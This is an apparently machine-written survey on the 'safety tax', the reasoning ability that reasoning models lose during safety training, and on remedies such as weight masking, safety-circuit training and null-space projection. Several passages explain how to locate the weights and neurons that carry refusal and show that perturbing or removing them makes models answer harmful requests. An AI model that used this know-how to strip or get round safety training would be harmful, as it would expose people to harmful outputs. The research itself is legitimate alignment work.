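# Parameter protection, data mixing and KL penalties for keeping reasoning during safety training

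## How safety training can weaken a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. OpenAI released the first large one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose weights and training recipe it made public. Such models beat ordinary chat models at mathematics, science and code. They also tend to answer harmful requests more often, so developers train them further to refuse or safely handle such requests. This safety training often undoes some of the accuracy gained from reasoning training, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Their proposed remedies range from freezing the weights that reasoning depends on to mixing some mathematics into the safety data.

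### Reasoning training, then safety training

The chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is ordinary text that the model generates before its final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model as a function that takes a prompt and returns a trace and an answer. It adds that these models have no obvious structural difference from chat models, except for designs that reason in hidden states instead of text. The ability to reason therefore depends on the values of the same weights that any later training will change.

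Three training methods recur in this field. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses by raising the log-probability of each response given its prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Older preference methods needed a separate reward model to score responses. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) explains that DPO removes this need by treating alignment as a classification problem.

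Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model samples several answers to a prompt and a reward function scores them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty term keeps the model near a reference copy. SFT and DPO supervise or rank fixed outputs, whereas GRPO trains on the model's own outputs. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) draws this contrast for a safety recipe that uses all three in turn.

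*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the best-known account of how these methods fit together. Applying GRPO directly to a base model, with rewards for correct answers and proper format, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the released model, the company started with a few thousand example conversations, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, followed by SFT on mixed data. A final reinforcement learning stage combined reasoning problems with rewards for helpfulness and safety. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B were trained in much the same way.

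Academic groups usually take a cheaper route. They start from an existing chat model, run SFT on long traces, and then add safety in a separate phase. They add safety last partly because reasoning training often damages it, even when the starting model was safe. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) say they know of no practical way to prevent this damage during reasoning training.

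### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured what that separate phase costs. They downloaded s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct, and ran SFT on 1,000 safety examples for 5 epochs, that is, five passes through the data. They used full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, at a learning rate of 5e-5. (The learning rate sets the size of each update, and one this high may itself account for part of the damage.)

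They tried two datasets. To make the first, DirectRefusal, they took harmful questions and refusals from an existing collection and put the same trace before every refusal: "I should not answer this question!" The second was a sample of SafeChain, whose long traces came from a DeepSeek-R1 model. In one SafeChain example, a request for classified FBI information, the trace covers possible reasons for the request, the relevant law and who could be harmed before reaching a polite refusal.

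The team measured reasoning with AIME24 (30 competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure safety, they gave each model 1,000 unseen harmful prompts and counted the answers that a moderation model classified as harmful. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
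| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal with eight GPUs almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model eight points worse at reasoning than the chat model had been before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average reasoning score by only seven points, but almost a third of the answers remained harmful, so these results don't show which dataset offers the better trade-off between safety and reasoning. The AIME24 results also call for some caution, since the ten-point drop after SafeChain amounts to three questions.

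Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other models with the same Qwen base, this time reporting accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek-32B) from 55.6% to 40.4%, the same score as the chat model, and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3%. LIMO-32B's accuracy fell from 49.5% to 34.9%, and its harmful answers fell from 29.5% to 1.2%. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-32B's accuracy by only one point, but 42.1% of the model's answers were still harmful. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy by eight points and raised harmful answers by one point.

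*SAVeR²*, a later paper by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), defines the safety tax formally. Let J(θ) be the model's expected score on reasoning tasks with weights θ, and let θ₀ be the weights before safety training. The safety tax is then max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)), which is zero if the score improves. By this measure, safety training with DirectRefusal imposed a tax of 30.9 points on s1.1-32B.

That number generalises quite well to other models given full fine-tuning on the same dataset. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that s1.1-7B fell from 57.8% to 18.5% over four benchmarks, and s1.1-32B from 68.4% to 47.0% on a slightly different set. The losses were smaller in *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a lighter form of training that freezes the original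 weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. DirectRefusal lowered the score of Qwen3-0.6B by about four points and that of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation by about five, while Qwen3-8B gained two. The safety gains were also weaker. The DeepSeek distillation still gave harmful responses to 32% of prompts on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, down from 52%.

Huang and colleagues warn that their SFT results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GRPO with a single safety reward lowered average capability from 65.5% to 61.8% on a 7-billion-parameter model, and by less than a percentage point on a 14-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek's own final training stage showed no such loss, with accuracy rising from 78.1% to 79.8% on AIME 2024 and from 95.4% to 97.3% on MATH-500.

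That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. The model trained on reasoning problems for all 1,700 steps of the stage, and the helpfulness and safety rewards were added only for the final 400, so continued gains from the reasoning problems could have masked any harm from those rewards. The company itself rates the finished model's inherent safety as moderate. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that every form of safety training must lower reasoning. The large losses come from a phase that contains only safety examples.

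### Three possible causes

Safety training may weaken reasoning by overwriting weights that reasoning uses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after full fine-tuning on safety data. They computed the stable rank of the weight change in each layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions the change extends over. It was between 40 and 100 for most layers, whereas earlier studies had suggested that one direction, or a few, can govern refusal. They conjecture that most of the change was therefore unnecessary and that some of it interfered with weights critical for reasoning. Consistent with this, rank-1 LoRA training on DirectRefusal made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept accuracy close to the original.

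Some support comes from *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), which reports that reasoning and safety are entangled within individual neurons and that reasoning training disproportionately changes safety-critical neurons. This is evidence that reasoning training harms safety, so applying it here requires assuming that safety training can harm reasoning in the same way. If overwriting is the main cause, the natural remedy is to find the weights or directions that matter for reasoning and prevent safety training from changing them. The LoRA result does not quite establish that, however, because a constrained update may help simply by being smaller.

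Another possibility is that the model learns to think briefly from training examples with short reasoning traces. Over five epochs, DirectRefusal presents the same six-word trace 5,000 times and no long traces. SafeChain's long traces did less damage, which is consistent with this explanation. Lee and colleagues ran a more controlled test by removing the traces from the refusals in their training data and leaving the harmless examples unchanged. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation scored 64.1% on reasoning after this training, compared with 67.6% when the traces were kept, and Qwen3-0.6B scored 42.0% compared with 44.0%. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilises the model's habit of reasoning, but they say the experiment does not isolate this mechanism.

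Some results don't fit well with the brevity explanation. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, R1-ACT, a safety dataset whose traces assess each request in a structured way, lowered s1.1-7B to 21.1%, almost as low as DirectRefusal did. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a short but coherent line of safety reasoning can match a long one on safety, which suggests that safety examples don't need length as such. To the extent that brevity is the problem, the remedies are to use safety examples with proper reasoning traces or to mix long mathematical traces with the refusals.

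I think the published interventions best support the explanation that safety training weakens reasoning because the training text is unlike the model's own output.

Huang and colleagues guessed at this when training on SafeChain, which a DeepSeek-R1 model had written, weakened DeepSeek-32B's reasoning so little. Xie and colleagues tested it by having s1.1-7B rewrite the DirectRefusal examples in its own words before training on them. Average accuracy after training was 48.7% with the rewritten examples and 18.5% with the originals, while the share of safe responses was slightly lower (96.3% against 99.5%). With the total held at 600 examples, raising the rewritten share from none to all increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

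Lee and colleagues ran the reverse test, having two models of similar size generate safety data for each other. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on text from a DeepSeek distillation. Neither experiment is conclusive. A model can lengthen a six-word trace when it rewrites it, so some of the benefit of rewriting may come from longer traces. The rewritten data also still left s1.1-7B nine points below where it started. If unfamiliar text causes the loss, the remedies are own-distribution data, meaning training text the model writes or rewrites itself, and penalties on drift from the starting model.

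These causes can easily operate together. Unfamiliar text should produce larger updates, and larger updates are more likely to change weights that reasoning depends on. So when a remedy works, that is only modest evidence for the cause it was designed to address.

### Four families of remedy

Parameter protection is any method that stops safety training from changing chosen weights or directions in weight space. Replay mixes reasoning examples into the safety training data. Safety data with traces replaces bare refusals with examples that show reasoning about the request before the answer. A KL penalty is a training term, with strength beta, that penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the frozen copy from before safety training. Own-distribution data also limits this movement, by using text the model can learn from with little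 change to its output probabilities.

The question is which family of methods keeps the most reasoning at equal safety and equal cost. Safety has to be held equal because a method that leaves the model unchanged would keep all of its reasoning. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, accuracy held at 58.0%, but the safety score also stayed at its pre-training-run level of 38.3%. The comparison also has to account for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Before safety training, the same model answered every harmless prompt on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, but after full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal it answered only about half of them.

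Training time varies just as widely. In the original experiment, training on SafeChain took 1.47 times as long as training on DirectRefusal because SafeChain's traces were longer. Lee and colleagues needed about 3 hours to generate safety data with Qwen3-0.6B and train the model on it. GRPO took 21.3 hours on the same model and scored about two points higher on reasoning but worse on safety.

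## Freezing or masking the weights that reasoning depends on

Developers can score each weight for its importance to reasoning and freeze the highest-scoring ones so that safety training doesn't overwrite them. Some groups instead train only the weights that matter most for safety.

### From reasoning examples to a mask

The procedure starts with a set of reasoning examples, each made up of a problem x and a response y that contains a trace and an answer. For each example, a backward pass through the model gives the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is how fast that log-probability changes as each weight changes. The diagonal Fisher score of weight i is the average of its squared gradient over the examples:

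Fᵢ = average of (∂ log π(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the response, and θᵢ is the weight. A high score means that a small change to the weight would noticeably alter the probability of reasoning text. The gradients must be squared before they are averaged, because otherwise gradients of 1 and −1 from two examples would average to zero, even though the weight matters for both.

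This score has two versions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the textbook definition, in which the model itself generates the responses. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the empirical Fisher, which takes the responses from a dataset. The empirical version is much faster to compute for a reasoning model because it doesn't require generating thousands of long traces. But it measures sensitivity to the dataset's text, which may not resemble what the model would write.

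The next step is to choose a cut-off, such as the top 10% of scores. No theory fixes this number. Safety training can still damage reasoning if the cut-off protects too few weights, and has few weights left to change if it protects too many. Ranking the scores is also difficult for large models, because the scores for 70 billion weights don't fit on one ordinary GPU. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) solve this by estimating a rough threshold from a random 1% of the weights in each layer. They then go through the model layer by layer, discard the scores below the threshold, and sort only the rest.

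The result is a mask, with mᵢ = 0 for each protected weight and mᵢ = 1 for the rest. Safety training then runs as usual, except that it multiplies each gradient by the mask:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ ∂L/∂θᵢ

L is the loss on the safety data and η is the learning rate. Protected weights receive a gradient of zero, so they should not change.

### What the Fisher score measures

The score has a precise link to the KL divergence, the measure of distance between two models' output probabilities that a KL penalty charges for. Let δ be the vector of weight changes since the start of safety training, and expand the KL divergence from the starting model in powers of δ. The constant term is zero because the two models are identical when δ = 0. The linear term is zero because KL is never negative, so it has its minimum at that point. The first term that survives is quadratic:

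KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

F is the full Fisher matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of the gradients for weights i and j. Springer and colleagues show that the approximation's error grows with the cube of the change, so the approximation is accurate only for small changes. If the off-diagonal entries are zero, the formula reduces to half the sum of Fᵢδᵢ², and each weight contributes to the total separately.

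Suppose three weights have Fisher values of 100, 1 and 0.01, and safety training changes each by 0.1. The estimated drift is ½ × (100 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.01), or about 0.505. Freezing the first weight cuts it to about 0.005. Masking works best in cases like this, where one weight accounts for 99% of the drift and the other two remain free to learn safety.

Freezing a weight can increase the damage to reasoning when F has nonzero off-diagonal entries. Suppose F = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] for two weights, and safety training changes them by (0.1, −0.1). The two changes nearly cancel in their effect on the output, so the estimated damage is ½ × (0.01 + 0.01 − 0.018) = 0.001. Freezing the second weight leaves a change of (0.1, 0), which raises the estimate to 0.005. The diagonal score would wrongly predict that freezing helps, because it estimates the damage at 0.01 without freezing and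 0.005 with it.

In practice the damage could be even larger, because the remaining weight may have to move further to make up for the frozen one. If safety depends on the difference between the two weights, the first weight must move by 0.2 to have the same effect, which causes damage of 0.02.

Using the full matrix would avoid the mistake, but for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. One alternative is to restrict directions instead of single weights, as Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do with gradient projection in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*.

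Because the Fisher score is linked to KL, it reflects changes in the probability of text rather than changes in accuracy. A model can reword its reasoning traces without losing accuracy, or reach a wrong answer because of one error in an otherwise unchanged trace. A low Fisher score on reasoning examples is a reason to expect accuracy to hold, but researchers still have to test it.

### A softer version, and RPSA

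Freezing treats a weight just above the cut-off as untouchable and one just below it as free. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017 for networks that learn one task after another, replaces the cut-off with a quadratic penalty:

total loss = L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

θᵢ⁰ is the weight's value before safety training, and λ sets how strongly the penalty resists change. The penalty is λ times the diagonal approximation of the KL divergence, so the method charges for estimated drift on the reasoning examples. If the safety loss pushes on a weight with a steady gradient g, the weight settles at a distance of g/(λFᵢ) from its starting point. Under the same push, a weight with a Fisher value of 100 therefore moves one ten-thousandth as far as a weight with a value of 0.01. Freezing is the extreme case, with an infinite penalty on some weights and none on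 the others.

The softer version lets an important weight move when safety training requires it. However, you have to store a copy of the starting weights and a score for each one, and tune λ. It also has the same problem with correlated weights, because it uses only the diagonal.

For reasoning models, the best-known example of the hard version is RPSA (reasoning-preserved safety alignment), a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues. According to Xie and colleagues, RPSA uses the diagonal of the Fisher information to identify the weights that are critical for reasoning, then freezes them during safety training. The two-weight example therefore applies directly to RPSA, though how much it matters depends on how strongly the important weights in real models are correlated.

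### Training only the weights that safety needs

One can find the few weights that safety training needs and freeze the rest, instead of choosing which weights to protect. This protects reasoning without needing reasoning examples, as long as the weights left trainable don't matter much for reasoning.

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Safety Circuit Alignment (SCA). SCA keeps the model's weights frozen while learning a mask that divides neurons into two groups. A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix in the model's MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately between the attention layers. The model must refuse when one group, the refusal circuit, runs without the other neurons, and must comply with harmful requests when the circuit is removed. A third term in the loss keeps the circuit small.

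The circuits they found contained between 0.74% and 0.80% of the neurons in three models with no safety training. On its own, each circuit refused 100% of the harmful prompts in BeaverTails, a dataset they hadn't used for the search, while the remaining neurons refused none. The intact models had refused between 16% and 48%. However, a circuit that refused every prompt, harmful or not, would also score 100% on this test.

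Safety training then changes only the circuit. Yu and colleagues place the mask inside the formula for the new weights:

W′ = W + MBA

W is the original matrix, which stays frozen. B and A are the two small matrices that LoRA trains, and M is the mask, which sets every row outside the circuit to zero. Attention weights don't change.

They compared this with ordinary LoRA and with SN-Tune, an earlier method that updates only neurons it identifies as safety-related. The table shows the percentages of harmful answers on HarmBench, correct answers on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, and refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest.

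| Model | Training | Harmful answers | GSM8K | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 50.3 | 50.3 | 0.8 |
| | LoRA, SFT | 17.0 | 45.8 | 18.8 |
| | SN-Tune, SFT | 0.0 | 31.5 | 86.4 |
| | SCA, SFT | 5.7 | 48.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 34.0 | 83.1 | 5.2 |
| | LoRA, SFT | 0.6 | 80.5 | 28.4 |
| | SN-Tune, SFT | 4.4 | 70.4 | 42.0 |
| | SCA, SFT | 6.9 | 83.2 | 6.8 |
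| | LoRA, DPO | 0.0 | 86.8 | 34.8 |
| | SCA, DPO | 0.0 | 81.7 | 17.6 |

On Llama-3-8B, SCA beat LoRA on all three measures. On Qwen with SFT, SCA preserved more mathematical ability than LoRA but produced more harmful answers. With DPO, it matched LoRA on safety but scored five points lower on GSM8K. SN-Tune did badly on mathematics in both models, so updating only a small set of "safety" neurons does not guarantee that a model keeps its mathematical ability. The choice of neurons and the training settings also matter.

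SCA probably refuses fewer harmless requests partly because it refuses fewer borderline requests of any kind. XSTest includes harmful prompts that resemble its harmless ones, and SCA did much less to reduce harmful answers on these. SFT with SCA lowered Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while SFT with LoRA lowered it to 50.5%.

Qi and colleagues choose individual weights instead of neurons. They define a model's safety, S(θ), as the average probability that its answers to harmful prompts are safe, according to a judge model. They then score each weight as

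|σ(θᵢ) × ∂S/∂θᵢ|

The gradient measures how strongly the weight affects safety, and the standard deviation σ is a proxy for how far fine-tuning is likely to move the weight. The gradient can't flow from the judge back to the model through discrete text tokens, so Qi and colleagues replace each token with a continuous approximation.

In a check of the scores, adding random noise to the highest-scoring 1% of weights in the chat version of Llama3-8B raised the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 15.3% to 59.1%. Adding the same noise to a random 1% of weights raised it only to 15.6%.

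The paper's training method, Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET), updates that top 1% for 100 steps on 800 safety examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut harmful answers on HarmBench from 72.4% to 7.2%, compared with 6.0% for full fine-tuning and 31.8% for LoRA. When the training data included reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 20.3% for SET and 18.9% for full fine-tuning. This is good evidence that safety training needs to change only a small fraction of the weights.

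The evidence that SET preserves other abilities is weaker. Qi and colleagues report scores on GSM8K, the knowledge test MMLU and the coding test HumanEval that are close to the original model's, while full fine-tuning lowered them. But they measured these scores on chat models, whereas the safety gains above come from base models with no prior safety training. Safety training has less to change in a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests, so the model's other abilities may be easier to preserve.

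They also tested Safety Preserving Adaptation, which is closer to RPSA but swaps the roles of safety and mathematics. It protects safety by training only the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores. Training on GSM8K problems this way raised the accuracy of the chat version of Llama3-8B from 71.1% to 78.0%, while harmful answers on HarmBench rose only from 15.0% to 15.6%. Training a random 10% of weights gave almost the same accuracy, 77.8%, but raised harmful answers to 26.1%. Importance scores can therefore identify which weights to leave unchanged, at least when the goal is to protect refusal.

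It is much less clear that this carries over to reasoning. Refusal is a fairly simple behaviour that a model can settle in its first few words, while a long mathematical trace draws on many skills over thousands of tokens. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues tested a reasoning model with long traces, so their results support masking in general more than as a remedy for the safety tax.

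### Can reasoning and safety weights be separated?

Masking works best if the weights that matter for reasoning are mostly different from those that matter for safety. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant experiment, based on the hypothesis that reasoning training leaves a model's safety mechanism intact but hides it behind an overactive reasoning mechanism. If so, removing the reasoning neurons should restore safe behaviour.

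Researchers scored neurons with the Wanda score, which multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of the input it receives. They then pruned the neurons that ranked in the top 40% on reasoning examples but not in the top 30% on safety examples. This sharply reduced harmful answers in 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillations (R1-7B and R1-8B), while pruning a random 20% of neurons did not.

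This shows that some neurons matter for reasoning and aren't needed for refusal, but the method discards the overlap before pruning, so it doesn't show that the two sets are separate overall. If the random 20% was meant to match the number of pruned neurons, half of the top reasoning neurons were also among the top safety neurons. Li and colleagues also give no reasoning scores for the pruned models, so we can't tell how much of the reasoning ability depended on the neurons they removed. *When Thinking Backfires* is evidence against separate sets, since it found reasoning and safety entangled within the same neurons.

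Another of their results suggests that some of the conflict between safety and reasoning doesn't come from changes to the weights. They put examples of safe refusals into R1-7B's prompt, without any training. Harmful answers on the AdvBench test fell from 29% to 1%, but accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 92% to 81%. Masking can't prevent this kind of loss, because no weights changed. However, longer prompts can lower a model's accuracy for unrelated reasons, so the drop may have little to do with safety.

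Li and colleagues turned the pruning result into a training method called SafeReAct, which uses the pruned model as a teacher. On harmful prompts, one loss trains LoRA adapters so that the full model's internal activations match the pruned model's in every fifth layer. On reasoning examples, a second loss keeps the activations close to those of the original model. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the first loss and ends with the two balanced. The method needs no written refusals, so it avoids training on text unlike the model's own.

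After 300 steps, R1-7B's harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 45% to 1%. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 91% on GSM8K and from 83% to 81% on MATH-500. LoRA training on SafeChain, with some reasoning examples added, left 8% of answers harmful, lowered MATH-500 accuracy to 70%, and used more than ten times the resources. The results were similar on three other models.

These are among the better results for any remedy, but they are weak evidence for separable weights. SafeReAct doesn't freeze the reasoning neurons, and its loss on reasoning examples, which directly resists changes to reasoning, may account for most of the results. Li and colleagues also chose the two pruning percentages using safety results on JailbreakBench and built the pruning step's safety examples from AdvBench. XSTest is a cleaner test because they used it for neither purpose, and on it R1-7B's harmful answers fell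 from 27% to 5%.

### Where masking breaks

The most basic problem is that reasoning and safety can depend on the same weights. Freezing a shared weight gives up some safety, leaving it free risks some reasoning, and a mask can only choose between the two. Redundancy makes this less serious. When Yu and colleagues searched the same model for a refusal circuit several times, each search found a working circuit, but any two circuits had on average only 26% of their combined neurons in common. If many different sets of weights can support safety, training may be able to find one that mostly avoids the weights reasoning depends on. SCA doesn't look for such a circuit, however, because its search includes no reasoning examples.

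Fisher scores can also become outdated, because training changes the model after they are measured. Guo and colleagues tracked this with the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. When they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity for refusals rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the final MLP layer. In a comparison model trained on science questions, sensitivity for those questions rose only 1.2-fold.

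That contrast is mildly encouraging for protecting reasoning, because it suggests that scores for knowledge tasks last longer than scores for refusal. But answering science questions differs from writing long traces, and Guo and colleagues measured the effect of harmless data rather than safety training. Yu and colleagues followed a model through safety training and found that the overlap between refusal circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints. The starting model's circuit eventually overlapped by only about 60% with later ones.

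Springer and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that protecting any fixed set of directions will fail if training goes on long enough. They assume that a skill depends on a few sensitive directions, that the first updates avoid those directions, and that the curvature of the training loss then bends later updates towards them. Under these assumptions, movement in the sensitive directions grows with at least the square of training time. Damage to the skill grows with the square of that movement, and so with at least the fourth power of training time, which means that doubling the length of training would multiply the damage by at least 16.

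This work is about safety lost during later fine-tuning, but the mathematics applies to any skill that can be defined by a set of good responses, including reasoning. A hard mask offers some protection because frozen weights can't drift. But a sensitive direction usually combines many weights, and the training path can still bend along the ones that remain free. Recomputing the scores every few hundred steps would help, but it would require more passes over the reasoning examples.

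With plain gradient descent, a weight doesn't move if its gradient is zero. Most fine-tuning uses the AdamW optimiser, which can still move that weight because it follows a running average of past gradients (momentum) and shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

Momentum does not move protected weights if the mask applies from the first step, because their running average of past gradients stays at zero. If researchers recompute the mask partway through training, newly protected weights keep moving for a while. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, about a third of the old average remains after ten steps.

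Weight decay shrinks weights regardless of their gradients. At the settings Qi and colleagues used for SET, it would shrink a frozen weight by only about two parts in a million over the whole run. With a decay of 0.1 and 5,000 steps at the same learning rate, it would shrink by 1% the weights that reasoning is most sensitive to.

Both leaks are easy to fix by leaving the protected weights out of the optimiser or copying their original values back after each step. SCA avoids the problem because the optimiser updates only A and B, and the mask sets their effect outside the circuit to zero.

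The last problem has no such fix. A frozen layer computes the same function as before, but the layers below it may now send it different inputs. If W is frozen and its input changes from h to h + Δh, its output changes by WΔh. The layers above can also change how the model uses that output. In SCA, over 99% of the MLP neurons and all the attention weights kept their original values, but Llama-3-8B still had a small loss of 1.4 points on GSM8K with SFT.

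Guo and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, a model's internal signal for refusing a harmful prompt still grew through the middle and late layers, much as it had before. But a competing signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher, so the model complied. The same could happen to reasoning if the frozen weights still support it but the trained weights steer the model towards a short answer or a refusal.

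## Restricting the direction or rank of the safety update

In the earlier example with F = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], freezing one of the two weights increased the estimated damage to reasoning because the sensitive direction, (1, 1), involves both. Removing that direction from the update instead changes a step of (0.1, 0) to (0.05, −0.05) and reduces the estimated damage from 0.005 to 0.00025. Both weights can still move, which is enough if safety depends on the difference between them.

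This idea comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. *LibContinual* (2025) describes two early versions, GPM and Adam-NSCL, and notes that both limit a network's ability to learn new tasks because they leave fewer directions to train in. Protecting single weights may limit it more. In results collected by *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022), Adam-NSCL lost 3.0, 3.7 and 7.2 points on earlier tasks in three image benchmarks. Elastic weight consolidation, which puts a quadratic penalty on changes to single weights, lost 2.8, 3.7 and 6.7 points, but its final accuracy over all tasks was between four and seven points lower.

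The difficulty in safety training is choosing the directions. NSPO takes them from the inputs to each layer, and OGPSA takes them from gradients on general tasks. LoRA limits only how many directions the update can use, not which ones.

### NSPO: keeping a layer's outputs fixed

NSPO (null-space constrained policy optimisation), which Niu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, is a version of GRPO that changes each layer's gradient before updating the weights.

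A linear layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W. Niu and colleagues run 1,000 general examples through the starting model, drawn from common-sense questions, mathematics and code. They store the vector that each token sends into the layer as one column of a matrix K, so the layer's outputs on the sample are WK. If safety training adds a change Δ for which ΔK = 0, these outputs stay the same:

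(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

K has one column per token, which makes it too large to work with directly. KKᵀ is much smaller, with 3,584 rows and columns for most layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and it contains the same information about unused directions. For any direction u, uᵀKKᵀu equals the squared length of Kᵀu, which is zero only if u is perpendicular to every stored input. The procedure for each layer is then:

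1. Decompose KKᵀ into eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the total squared size of the stored inputs along that eigenvector.
2. Keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 5e-4, and make them the columns of a matrix Û.
3. At every training step, replace the layer's safety gradient G with GÛÛᵀ.

Suppose the stored inputs are (1, 0) and (2, 0). Then KKᵀ = [[5, 0], [0, 0]], and (0, 1) is the only direction with an eigenvalue of zero. Projecting a gradient of (3, 4) onto this direction gives (0, 4). The outputs for both stored inputs stay fixed however long training lasts. The output for a new input, (1, 0.5), changes by twice the learning rate at each step, because the whole update is along (0, 1), which the stored inputs don't cover.

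Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough descent step using the projected gradient never increases the safety loss. The projected gradient's inner product with the original gradient is the squared norm of GÛ, which can't be negative. The inner product is zero if the safety gradient lies entirely in directions that general inputs already use, and then the model learns nothing.

NSPO needs the threshold because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so for any given direction, at least one stored input usually has some component along it. NSPO therefore keeps directions along which general inputs have only small components, and the equation above holds only approximately.

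### How much the projection settings matter

Niu and colleagues varied the threshold and the source and number of the examples on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over six safety tests and seven general tests.

| Setting varied | Value | Harmful answers | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | | 9.3 | 58.9 |
| Source of examples | Code | 4.4 | 59.2 |
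| | Common sense | 5.4 | 59.3 |
| | Mathematics | 4.9 | 59.3 |
| | Mix of all three | 4.5 | 59.3 |
| Number of examples | 512 | 4.1 | 58.8 |
| | 1,024 | 4.9 | 59.3 |
| | 1,536 | 4.8 | 59.4 |
| | 2,048 | 4.5 | 59.2 |
| Threshold | 0.05 | 4.2 | 59.1 |
| | 0.005 | 4.4 | 59.1 |
| | 0.0005 | 4.7 | 59.3 |

They interpret these results as a trade-off between general ability and safety. More examples leave fewer unused directions, which should protect general ability but limit safety gains, while a higher threshold should do the opposite. The threshold results fit this account, but a hundredfold change in the threshold changed the rate of harmful answers by only half a point. The sample-size results fit less well, because going from 1,024 to 2,048 examples slightly lowered both the general score and the rate of harmful answers.

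They also recommend mixing domains, but on this model the mix beat mathematics alone by only a hundredth of a point. Sampling only mathematics even led to a lower score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, than sampling common-sense questions (82.9% compared with 83.4%). These differences are too small to identify the best settings reliably.

Without the projection or a KL penalty, GRPO made the models safe but substantially weakened their general abilities. Adding the projection prevented most of that loss. Adding a KL penalty instead also prevented it, but made the models less safe. The paper gives the penalty's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, so it is hard to know how strong it was.

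In t-SNE plots of the weights before and after training, NSPO appears to move them further than either version of GRPO does. This suggests that its protection doesn't come simply from making smaller updates. The evidence is weak, however, because t-SNE reduces many dimensions to two and doesn't preserve distances reliably.

The projection is cheap. A training step on Llama3-8B-Instruct took 84.8 seconds with it and 81.2 seconds without it.

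### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a long trace

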